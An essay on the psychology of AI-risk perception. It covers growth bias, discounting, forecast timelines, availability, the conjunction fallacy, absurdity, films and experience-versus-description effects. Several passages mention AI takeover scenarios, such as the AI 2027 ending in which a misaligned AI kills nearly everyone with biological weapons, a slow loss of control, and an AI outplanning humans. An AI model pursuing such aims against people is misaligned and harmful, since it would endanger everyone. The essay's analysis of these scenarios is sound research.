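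*Position*, a 2026 paper which argues that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and puts the inflection point, after which growth slows, in the past. Its stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and it does not offer a rigorous forecast of its own. That seems the right way to read it, because the ceiling of an S-curve is very hard to estimate from early data. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to slow.

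Naam instead objects, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the charts measure performance on tests. Data on real work inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show AI completing much shorter tasks. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, even a person with no growth bias could look at METR's chart and expect too much too soon.

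The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI progress "exponential blindness", and treats a preprint that questioned METR's trend as an amusing example. This dismisses sceptics too quickly, because someone who doubts that a trend will continue may still understand compounding. Answering that doubt requires evidence about the trend.

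### Has anyone measured the bias for AI?

Nearly all the evidence above concerns pollution figures, epidemics and savings. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that growth bias also makes scenarios of rapid AI progress "feel" unrealistic, and so easy to dismiss. But they did not measure the bias in the people whose reactions they studied.

Meikle and Bonner tested for exponential growth bias about AI in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. They ran two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (April 2024). Participants tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do because they underestimated exponential growth. They also tended to reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the rate of progress themselves.

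The second result limits how much the first can explain. If people resist a conclusion that follows from their own growth rate, correcting their arithmetic may not change their minds. Meikle attributes the resistance to wishful thinking. Participants may also have had doubts the experiment did not capture, such as whether the growth would last for decades or whether faster computers would mean smarter machines. The experimenter knows the right answer to a question about savings, but nobody knows it for AI, so an answer counts as an underestimate only relative to a curve the experimenter has chosen.

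The university's article seems to show by accident how easily people underestimate exponential growth. It quotes Meikle saying that doubling a penny 64 times yields more than 184 billion dollars, but the true figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

One study is weak evidence for a general explanation of why people dismiss the risk. The experiments also differ from ordinary life, because participants get a series of numbers to continue. Most people have never seen a chart of AI progress and may not be extrapolating at all. They may instead assume that next year will be much like this one. That assumption would also make superhuman AI look remote, but teaching people about compound growth would do little to change it unless they also saw the data.

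### Discounting

A distant date can matter in another way, even to someone who has judged it correctly. People tend to care less about a cost or benefit the longer they must wait for it, which economists call discounting. A common formula for how people do this is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is how much the harm would matter if it happened now, D is the delay, k is how steeply the person discounts, and V is how much the harm matters to them today. This is hyperbolic discounting. Take a harm of 100 units and, for easy arithmetic, a k of 0.25 per year. A delay of one year cuts its weight from 100 to 80, a loss of a fifth. Moving it from five years away to six cuts it from 44 to 40, a loss of only a tenth. Under exponential discounting, which resembles a bank's interest rate, each extra year would take off the same proportion.

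The difference can make people put things off indefinitely. Suppose a safeguard costs 60 units and prevents a harm of 100 four years after the payment. If the payment is due today, the harm weighs only 50 against the cost of 60, so the safeguard does not seem worth buying. If the payment is due in ten years, the harm weighs 22 against a cost of 17, so the safeguard seems worth buying. A person who discounts this way will sincerely support paying for the safeguard in ten years, then change their mind when the payment is due.

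Discounting lowers how much a future harm matters to someone, not how likely they think it is, so it might help explain low felt risk or low salience, but not low credence. Growth bias makes the date itself seem further off, and the two effects can add up. With the same k, a harm expected in 20 years has a weight of about 17, while one expected in five has a weight of 44. Someone who mistakes five years for 20 would therefore give the danger less than half the weight they would give it if they had the date right.

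In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber applied hyperbolic discounting to climate change, where people must make sacrifices now for uncertain benefits much later. But she also warned that it mostly describes how people care less about later harms, without explaining why. To apply it to AI, researchers would need to measure how steeply people discount an AI catastrophe in particular.

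### Where forecasters put the date

Both explanations assume that superhuman AI is, or at least seems, a long way off. Forecasters disagree widely about how far off it is. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now gives some of the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts.

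| Source | When asked | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if before 2100 |
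| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. "Weakly general AI" is a much lower bar than beating top experts at nearly everything. The institute's dates also apply only if such AI arrives this century. Its experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so their answers imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The AI Impacts survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

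The AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, has changed a great deal. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. After a review in February 2026, the group expected human-level AI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Then in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI, and the whole AI Futures team came to expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027.

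One of the group's methods reaches 2027 by assuming that "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments, keeps improving at its recent rate. An exponential extrapolation of how much AI speeds up employees' work gives a later date, mid-2028. The forecast date can depend as much on what the forecaster measures as on whether they assume linear or exponential growth.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the new date. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shares much of the group's alarm but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He adds that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly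 shift the dates it predicts, which would also explain why the group's forecasts have changed so much.

Even so, "far future" no longer describes the claim well. The latest median in the table is 2050, when a person who is 40 today will be 64. Someone can still reasonably disagree with the forecasts and expect superhuman AI much later, or never, but they can't say that the people warning about it are talking about the distant future.

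An early date does not seem to be enough to make people take the claim seriously. The day after the AI Futures Project's November post, the blogger Wennerberg (2026) wrote in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that very few people outside a small community do. This is one man's impression, and most people had presumably not heard the new date. But anyone who has heard it and still dismisses the claim cannot be doing so because the date is remote, since a catastrophe one year away would keep 80% of its weight under the discounting formula above. Such a person must doubt the date, doubt the catastrophe, or find the whole story hard to take in.

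## Why unfamiliar scenarios seem unlikely: imagination, fiction and absurdity

A scenario can be hard to believe because nothing like it comes to mind. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples or images of it, a shortcut psychologists call availability. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested this in a series of experiments with 877 people. In one, 152 people considered five consonants, including K, and said whether each appeared more often as the first or third letter of English words. 105 of them chose the first position for most of the letters, although all five are more common in third place. Words that start with K, such as "kitchen", come to mind much more easily than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

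The shortcut usually helps because common things tend to come to mind easily, and Tversky and Kahneman found that availability generally correlated with actual frequency. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they compared such shortcuts to judging an object's distance by how sharp it looks, which often works but leads people to overestimate distances on a hazy day.

Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so people have to judge the chance of one by imagining it. In Tversky and Kahneman's example of an expedition, someone who vividly pictures many mishaps will consider the trip very dangerous, whether or not they are likely. Someone else may badly underestimate the danger because the real hazards are hard to imagine or never occur to them.

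Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning were more inclined to expect it than those who imagined Ford winning, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

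### Diseases that are easy and hard to picture

These results don't show what happens when people try to imagine something and can't. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told students about a made-up illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. For some students, the symptoms were familiar: low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. For others, they were a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. All the students then judged how likely they were to catch it.

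When the symptoms were familiar, students who imagined the disease thought they were more likely to get it than students who only read about it. When the symptoms were obscure, trying to imagine the disease made it seem less likely. The students apparently took the difficulty of picturing an inflamed liver as a sign that they would not get one, although how hard a symptom is to picture doesn't affect how contagious a disease is.

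An AI catastrophe is hard to imagine, like the disease with obscure symptoms. Marta, the nurse from the earlier example, can easily picture a flood in her street or a ward full of flu patients. To picture an AI takeover, she would have to imagine software gaining power over people by means that nobody can specify. If she tries and fails, she may conclude that a takeover probably won't happen.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare superhuman AI to a chess grandmaster, who reliably beats a novice with plans the novice does not understand. The novice can be sure of losing without being able to say how. Similarly, people who accept that an AI could plan much better than humans should expect some trouble picturing how it would win, so for them that trouble is a poor guide to how likely it is to win. A sceptic may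 reply that there is not enough reason to believe an account that leaves out how the AI would win. Whether that justifies doubt is a separate question from why people feel it.

Sherman and colleagues' result can only partly explain reactions to AI. Their participants tried to imagine something because an experimenter asked them to, but most people have probably never tried to picture an AI takeover in detail. The result is also old, concerns a minor illness, and might not hold up in larger studies. The original experiments on psychological distance also looked convincing until other researchers repeated them with much larger samples.

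People may also stop judging risk by how easily examples come to mind once a subject matters to them. *Constructing perceptions of vulnerability* describes an experiment in which participants recalled either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. Participants who did not consider heart disease relevant to themselves felt more at risk after recalling three, because three were easier to recall than eight. Those who did consider it relevant relied on what they recalled rather than how easily they recalled it. If people judge AI risk the same way, difficulty imagining a catastrophe should most affect those who think AI has little to do with them. It would explain less about why someone who follows the subject closely still finds catastrophe improbable.

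### When detail persuades

If people doubt what they can't picture, one remedy is a detailed story. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells one month by month. In one of its two endings, China steals an advanced AI model from an American company, the two countries race each other, and an AI with the wrong aims eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman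 called this error the conjunction fallacy.

Some of the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain this way, because each participant saw only one option. At a conference on forecasting in 1982, 115 people, most of them professional analysts, took part. Half estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. The other half estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. Adding the invasion made the prediction more specific and so less probable, but the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%). The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which seems to have made the break easier to believe.

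The same thing could happen to a reader of *AI 2027*. Suppose that before she opens it, she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, by any route, at 5%. She also makes these guesses about what such a catastrophe would involve:

| What has to happen | Her estimate | Chance that everything so far happens |
|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| If so, China has stolen an American model | 50% | 2.5% |
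| If so, a race between the two countries leads to the disaster | 60% | 1.5% |
| If so, the AI uses biological weapons | 30% | 0.45% |

By her own figures, the story has less than a 0.5% chance of coming true. If she finishes reading and says there is a 10% chance of events going roughly like that, she has overestimated its probability by a factor of about 22 and given it twice the probability she gave to catastrophes of every kind.

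She might respond by raising her 5%. That could be sensible if, for example, she learned from the scenario that AI companies want to use their systems to build better ones, which bears on how fast AI could advance. But if she raises her estimate only because she can now picture the disaster, she has no new evidence that it is likely. She could check by asking whether an equally vivid story with a happy ending would have made her more confident of that ending. *AI 2027* also has a less disastrous ending, in which the American company slows down. If each ending makes its own outcome seem more likely to its readers, at least part of the effect must come from the storytelling, as it did for Carroll's students.

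Asking people for numbers of cases instead of percentages can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the narrower description. When another group estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only about 25% made that mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 ways the next few years might go, count those that end in catastrophe, and then count how many of those include the theft, the race and the biological weapons.

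### One story and many

Someone who rightly thinks the scenario in *AI 2027* is very unlikely to come true as written may wrongly conclude that AI catastrophe is just as unlikely. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Ruling out one route would lower that only to about 9%.

People tend to misjudge both sorts of probability. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag.

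| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times in a row, when 90% are red | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once, when 50% are red | 50% |
| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries, when 10% are red | 52% |

Most people preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red in seven tries, so they chose the worse bet each time. They overestimated the chance that several likely things would all happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely things would.

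The argument for AI risk has both structures. Its steps must all hold, so this bias should make people too ready to accept it. But a capable system with the wrong aims could do damage in many different ways, and the same bias should lead people to underrate the chance that at least one of them succeeds. The experiments do not show which error is larger for AI.

Listing the ways AI could cause a catastrophe may not make one seem more likely. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reports seven main experiments and six supplementary ones in which telling people more about the causes of an outcome could make it seem less likely. This happened when people learned how low the probability of each separate cause was, even if they also knew the total, seemingly because the small numbers lowered their overall estimate. A campaigner who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, made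 up of 4% from biological weapons, 3% from cyberattacks and 3% from a slow loss of control, might therefore persuade people less than one who says only 10%.

Detail seems to make a scenario more persuasive when it supplies a cause that people already find believable, as the hypothetical invasion of Poland did in the 1982 study. Trippenbach and colleagues give examples of details that probably don't help, such as swarms of tiny machines that take people apart molecule by molecule. A reader who doubts that such machines are possible gets a vivid picture but also another reason to disbelieve the scenario.

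### Does the unfamiliar seem more dangerous?

One experiment appears to contradict the idea that people dismiss unfamiliar threats. In *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) had students rate the harmfulness of invented food additives whose names varied in how easy they were to pronounce. According to Medical Xpress (2009), every name had 12 letters, with "Magnalroxate" among the easiest and "Hnegripitrom" among the hardest. Students rated the additives with difficult names as more harmful. They also thought these additives were newer, and the analysis suggested that this apparent novelty explained the higher harm ratings.

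In a third study, people expected amusement-park rides with difficult names to be both more likely to make them sick and more exciting. If the same were true of superhuman AI, its strangeness ought to make it more frightening.

The finding about additives has not held up well. In a 2015 conference poster, *If it's difficult to pronounce, it might not be risky*, Bahník and Vranka report that the effect disappeared when they made up new names. They reached the same conclusion in a 2017 paper of the same title, after drawing a wider sample of names. The original result seems to have depended on the particular names that Song and Schwarz used. A researcher who tests only a few names can mistake something peculiar to them for a general effect.

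Even if the effect were reliable, it would not contradict the experiment on imagining a disease. The students who rated the additives assumed the additives existed and judged how harmful they were, while those who imagined a disease judged whether something would happen to them. A person might find the idea of superhuman AI alarming because it is so strange, and still think nobody will ever build it.

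### The absurdity heuristic

Some people say that they can find no flaw in the argument for AI risk but that its conclusion sounds silly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, discussed this reaction in a 2007 blog post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. The absurdity heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people treat a claim as improbable because it is unlike anything they consider normal. Yudkowsky described it as the mirror image of representativeness, a shortcut identified by Tversky and Kahneman in which people think something is probable because it resembles what they expect, as when they call Linda a feminist because she resembles one. His examples of events that seem absurd included a thinking machine, which people call impossible because it does not resemble any machine they know, and an egg unscrambling itself.

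People who dismiss claims because they sound absurd are usually right. Eggs don't unscramble themselves, and a person who investigated every bizarre claim would have no time for anything else. But people react the same way to things that break the laws of physics and things that are merely new to them. Someone in 1800 might have found a perpetual motion machine and a conversation between London and New York equally absurd.

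Such reactions fit Kahneman's (2002) description of intuitions, in his Nobel Prize lecture *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, as thoughts and preferences that come quickly and without much reflection. That would explain why a person can feel sure that AI catastrophe is ridiculous before hearing the argument, and why the feeling may persist even if she finds no flaw in the argument.

Yudkowsky proposed the absurdity heuristic as an explanation but did not test it. Research on representativeness supports the idea that people judge probability by resemblance, but it does not show that this is why they doubt AI risk. The heuristic is also hard to distinguish from ordinary disbelief. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million after careful thought may also call it absurd, but she is using the word to state her conclusion, not to explain it. The heuristic better explains the reaction of someone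 who calls the idea absurd but, when asked, cannot say which step of the argument she rejects.

Finding an idea absurd is different from being unable to imagine it. People can picture an egg unscrambling itself, especially if they have seen a film of an egg breaking played backwards, but they reject the idea because it doesn't fit how they think the world works. This distinction matters for AI because most people already have a picture of an AI catastrophe from films.

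### Films as evidence

In another 2007 post, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky wrote that when advanced AI came up, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. The truck driver quoted earlier did the same. Yudkowsky objected that people reason from these stories as if they were history, even though screenwriters choose events to make a good story, so the events are not evidence of what a real AI would do.

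This mistake can lead to either fear or dismissal. One viewer may worry about AI because she remembers the killer robots, while another may hear a researcher's warning, notice that it sounds like the plot of a film, and assume such things happen only in films. Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* helped the public imagine losing control of AI, but also left the impression that an AI takeover belongs in stories about supervillains and not in serious debate. They don't test whether the films left that impression.

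If people judged likelihood by availability alone, meaning how easily something comes to mind, decades of films like *Terminator* should have made an AI takeover seem likely. Few imaginary disasters come to mind as easily. For the films to have the opposite effect, people must remember where the image came from and count that source against anything that resembles it. That is possible, but it is a more complicated explanation than "people can't imagine it", and the two are somewhat at odds, since a person who dismisses AI risk because it reminds her of *Terminator* has no trouble imagining that version. She may have trouble imagining any other, including one with no robots in which companies and governments gradually hand over control.

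### The case that films make people worry too much

Agar and Vilaça argue that science fiction has skewed people's judgement towards fear. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's concept of charisma, a quality that sets certain individuals apart and makes others treat them as if they had superhuman powers. They say threats can also be charismatic, and their main example is Skynet, the AI that launches a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. They compare it to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more concern than the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered.

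Agar and Vilaça then distinguish two reasons why worry about a threat might change. One is new evidence about the threat, such as a report that the climate is warming faster than expected. The other is something unrelated to how likely the threat is, such as a well-made film. *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus destroys civilisation, got people talking about fungal pandemics without making one more likely. They accept that the arrival of ChatGPT was a genuine reason to worry somewhat more about superhuman AI, but they suspect that Skynet accounts for part of the increase in worry.

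This matters to them because they think people can only worry about so much at once, an idea they take from the psychologist Elke Weber. On that view, people who worry about Skynet will worry less about dangers that are less glamorous. They are especially concerned about climate change, which can look like little more than bad weather to people in rich countries.

To show that people worry too much about superhuman AI, Agar and Vilaça would need to estimate how much worry it deserves, which they explicitly decline to do. They also present no data on how much people do worry. The available polls give little sign that Skynet has displaced concern about climate change, which people ranked above AI in the Seismic Foundation's survey. That doesn't refute Agar and Vilaça, because even a little worry is too much if the danger is negligible, but it does suggest that AI's charisma on screen hasn't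 made it a high priority for the public.

If, as Agar and Vilaça argue, a film is no reason to worry more about AI, then a warning's resemblance to a film is no reason to worry less. Yudkowsky would agree with them that *Terminator* is not evidence, but they differ over which way it misleads people. Researchers could measure this effect.

### What studies of science fiction have found

The closest studies concern weapons and robots. Young and Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. But this is only a correlation, and people who already distrust machines may choose different films. In the experimental part of the study, which is a better test of cause and effect, reminding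 people of such films before asking their opinion made no difference on average, although it seemed to affect the most avid viewers.

Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) found the opposite association in *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, a survey of 379 older adults. The more robots from films and other media participants could recall, the less anxious they were about robots. Many robots on screen are friendly, so the effect of science fiction may depend on which stories a person has seen. This is also a correlation, and the survey was about robots that might help older people at home.

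Neither study measured whether people believe that superhuman AI could end in catastrophe. Someone can oppose autonomous weapons because the weapons might kill the wrong people, without expecting them to rebel. Together the two studies are very weak evidence about how films affect views of AI risk, and they don't support the claim that films have made people dismiss the risk or the claim that films have made people fear it too much. Researchers could run a cheap, direct test by giving everyone the same argument for AI risk, mentioning *Terminator* in only half the copies, and then asking how likely they think a catastrophe is, how worried they are and whether the argument seemed serious.

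Films about other dangers have apparently increased concern about them. Agar and Vilaça credit *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) with raising concern about climate change, although climate scientists do not take its sudden ice age seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, did the same for nuclear war. They argue that it succeeded because its audience could already connect it with real images. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many older viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

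## Feeling at risk: experience against description

"Risk as Feelings", a 2001 paper by George Loewenstein and three colleagues, proposes that people respond to a danger in two ways at once. They judge how likely and how harmful it is, and they also feel some amount of fear. Fear depends partly on things that have little to do with the odds, such as how vividly a person pictures the outcome, so it may not match the judgement. When the two differ, the fear, or the lack of it, often has more influence on what people do. For example, some of the older people who watched *The Day After* had lived through air raids, while younger viewers knew about them only from photographs and stories. That difference could affect how frightened they were, even if they all thought nuclear war equally likely.

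Elke Weber, one of the four, uses phobias as an example. A man terrified of lifts may know that taking the stairs to the twentieth floor does him no good and still be unable to stop. She thinks climate change has produced the opposite conflict, in which people who think it through conclude that it is serious but never become alarmed. Marta responds to AI in a similar way. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but feels very little.

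Weber explains the missing alarm in two steps. People take precautions mainly when they are worried, and they become worried mainly through personal experience.

### Does worry make people take precautions?

Feelings affect how risky things seem. Weber cites research in which people were more frightened by reports about "mad cow disease" than by reports that used a scientific name for it, though the name changes neither the likelihood nor the harm. In 1993, she and a colleague found that the possible outcomes and their probabilities were not enough to predict how risky business students considered various financial and health decisions. They also needed to know how much dread the students felt.

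There is less evidence that worry leads to action. Weber points out that women worry more than men about financial risks, and that they are more likely to join voluntary pension plans and contribute more to them. Survey data also suggest that in countries where people worry more about global warming, they are more willing to pay extra for petrol if that would reduce the harm. But both findings are correlations. Women may save more because they expect to live longer, and people who believe that warming is dangerous will tend to both worry about it and accept higher prices. To show that worry itself leads to action, researchers would need to compare people who hold the same beliefs but differ in how worried they are.

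Even when worry prompts people to act, they may not do much. Weber found that farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one. She calls this the single action bias, and suggests that the first step relieves the worry even when most of the danger remains. The farmers may also have decided that one measure was enough, or been unable to afford a second. If she is right, though, someone who becomes frightened about AI might sign a petition, feel better and do nothing more.

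### Belief and alief

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic response that can contradict what a person believes. Suppose a tourist steps onto the glass floor of a tall tower. She firmly believes the glass will hold, but her stomach lurches and she edges back towards the concrete. Her alief combines an impression (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and an urge (to get off). Telling her how thick the glass is may strengthen her belief without calming her, because she is reacting to how the drop looks.

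AI may produce the reverse. Marta believes there is a serious danger, but her alief is that everything is normal, because her street, her hospital ward and her phone look the same as they did yesterday.

The word "alief" describes Marta's state well but does not explain why her surroundings fail to alarm her. Some philosophers also doubt that alief is a distinct kind of mental state. They would say that the tourist has an ordinary belief along with an ordinary fear or habit, or that she only half believes the glass is safe. Some people who tell a pollster that an AI catastrophe is likely may also only half believe it. The tourist can show that she trusts the glass by walking across it, but Marta has no equally simple way to show that she means her 20%, because she could do very little alone to lower the risk.

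### Reading the odds and drawing the cards

Weber's second step is to argue that personal experience creates worry more effectively than statistics do. Her evidence comes largely from experiments on the description-experience gap, in which people give a rare event more weight when they read its probability than when they learn about it from a series of outcomes.

In a pair of experiments that Weber and two colleagues published in 2004, students chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck was worth $9. In the other deck, 45 of the 50 cards were worth $10 and five were worth nothing, so the average card was also worth $9. One group learned the values only by turning over cards, putting each one back, until they felt ready to choose a deck for a draw that could earn them real money. Only 24% of them chose the sure $9, so most accepted a 10% chance of getting nothing. In a second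 group, which saw charts with the exact amounts and odds, 72% chose the sure $9.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar experiment that included losses. Of 100 students in Haifa, half read descriptions of the gambles. The other half saw two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each click drew one outcome at random, and the students could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money, at two cents a point. The table shows three of the six problems, along with the card decks.

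| Sure option | Gamble | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $9 (Weber) | 90% chance of winning $10 | 28% | 76% |
| Win 3 points (Hertwig and colleagues) | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 points (Hertwig and colleagues) | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 3 points (Hertwig and colleagues) | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

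The last row is the most like a disaster. Twice as many students risked the large loss after sampling as after reading about it, although the gamble was slightly worse on average than the sure loss. In the third row, where the rare outcome was a big win, students who had sampled were less likely to gamble, so sampling did not simply make people bolder. In each case they chose as if the rare outcome were rarer than it was. Across all six problems, the share choosing a given option differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points. However, only 25 students in each group saw each problem, and one of the six differences was not statistically significant.

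Weber sees the same pattern in arguments about vaccines. Some parents refuse a certain vaccine after reading that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after getting it. Their child's doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated thousands of children and has probably never seen a seizure. Weber acknowledges that doctors and parents differ in other ways too, such as that doctors also have to think about public health.

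### Why sampling plays down rare events

One cause is that people stop looking too soon. The students in Haifa typically made 15 draws, about seven from each button. An outcome that comes up 10% of the time has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws (0.9⁷).

Drawing more often only partly corrects the tendency to underestimate rare outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source in which the rare outcome has a 10% chance. On average, they should see it twice. About 285 will see it exactly twice, 323 more often, and 392 once or never. The group's average is correct, but more people underestimate the chance than overestimate it, because the few who see the outcome many times pull the average up.

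In the actual experiment, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied, and this affected their choices. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected chose to risk it, but only six of the other 13 did.

The other proposed cause is that people give extra weight to whatever happened recently. A simple model of learning has them update their impression after each outcome:

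new impression = old impression + w × (latest outcome − old impression)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each new outcome counts. Each new outcome multiplies the influence of the earlier ones by 1 − w. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig point out in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018) that using the same w for every outcome always favours recent ones.

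Suppose a river floods a town in 1% of years. If a flood counts as 100 and a dry year as 0, the long-run average is 1. A resident with a w of 0.2 who has never seen a flood has an impression of 0. If the river floods, her impression jumps to 20, which is 20 times the long-run average. It falls to about 2 after ten dry years and below 1 after 14. The chance of 14 dry years in a row is about 87%, so she worries too little about 87% of the time and too much the rest of the time. That matches Weber's claim that people usually worry too little about rare dangers, and too much just after one strikes.

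Hertwig and colleagues also found signs of this. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

### How much of the gap is sampling error?

A student who never drew the losing outcome may have reasoned well from a misleading sample, and she was not underweighting that outcome. *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (Fox and Hadar, 2006) makes this objection after a reanalysis of the data from Haifa. Prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose when they know the odds, says that they give small probabilities too much weight. The paper argues that the theory can also explain the choices of the students who sampled, once the true odds are replaced with the frequencies each student saw. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*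 (Hadar and Fox, 2009) attributes much of the gap to the fact that people who sample may not know which outcomes are possible and which are certain.

If they are right, the gap can explain much less about how people respond to AI risk. Anyone who has heard the warnings knows that catastrophe is said to be possible. The gap might still help explain why people who have never heard of the danger don't think about it, but it would not explain why those who call extinction likely are so calm.

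There is good evidence that sampling error matters a great deal. *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities* (Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig, 2009) compares several studies. In one, the gap was 24 points when readers saw the true odds, but only five or six when they saw odds that matched another participant's draws. That comparison may overcorrect, though. As Wulff and colleagues note, if the other participant never drew the rare win, the reader has to choose between nothing and a certain $3. Everybody takes the $3, so the agreement isn't evidence of how people weigh rare events.

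Other researchers made sure that participants saw the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied. Hau and colleagues report a gap of 15 points in a study where people had to draw 100 times, and a gap of 19 points in one where they drew 80 times and the outcomes matched the true odds.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed the sampling error. They first found the modest but likely prize that each of 121 students valued as much as a 10% chance of $40 or a 20% chance of $20. Each student then chose between the likely prize and the unlikely larger one. Some read the odds. Others looked at all 100 balls in each of two boxes and had pencil and paper to keep a tally. Of those who read the odds, 56% chose the unlikely large prize, compared with 38% of those who had seen all the balls.

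In a second experiment, people made the same kind of choice repeatedly. They overestimated how often the rare outcome occurred but still chose as if it were rarer than it was. This is probably the closest this research comes to Marta, who gives a high estimate but has a muted response. But only small sums of money were at stake, and Barron and Ursino cite an earlier study in which people's estimates were accurate.

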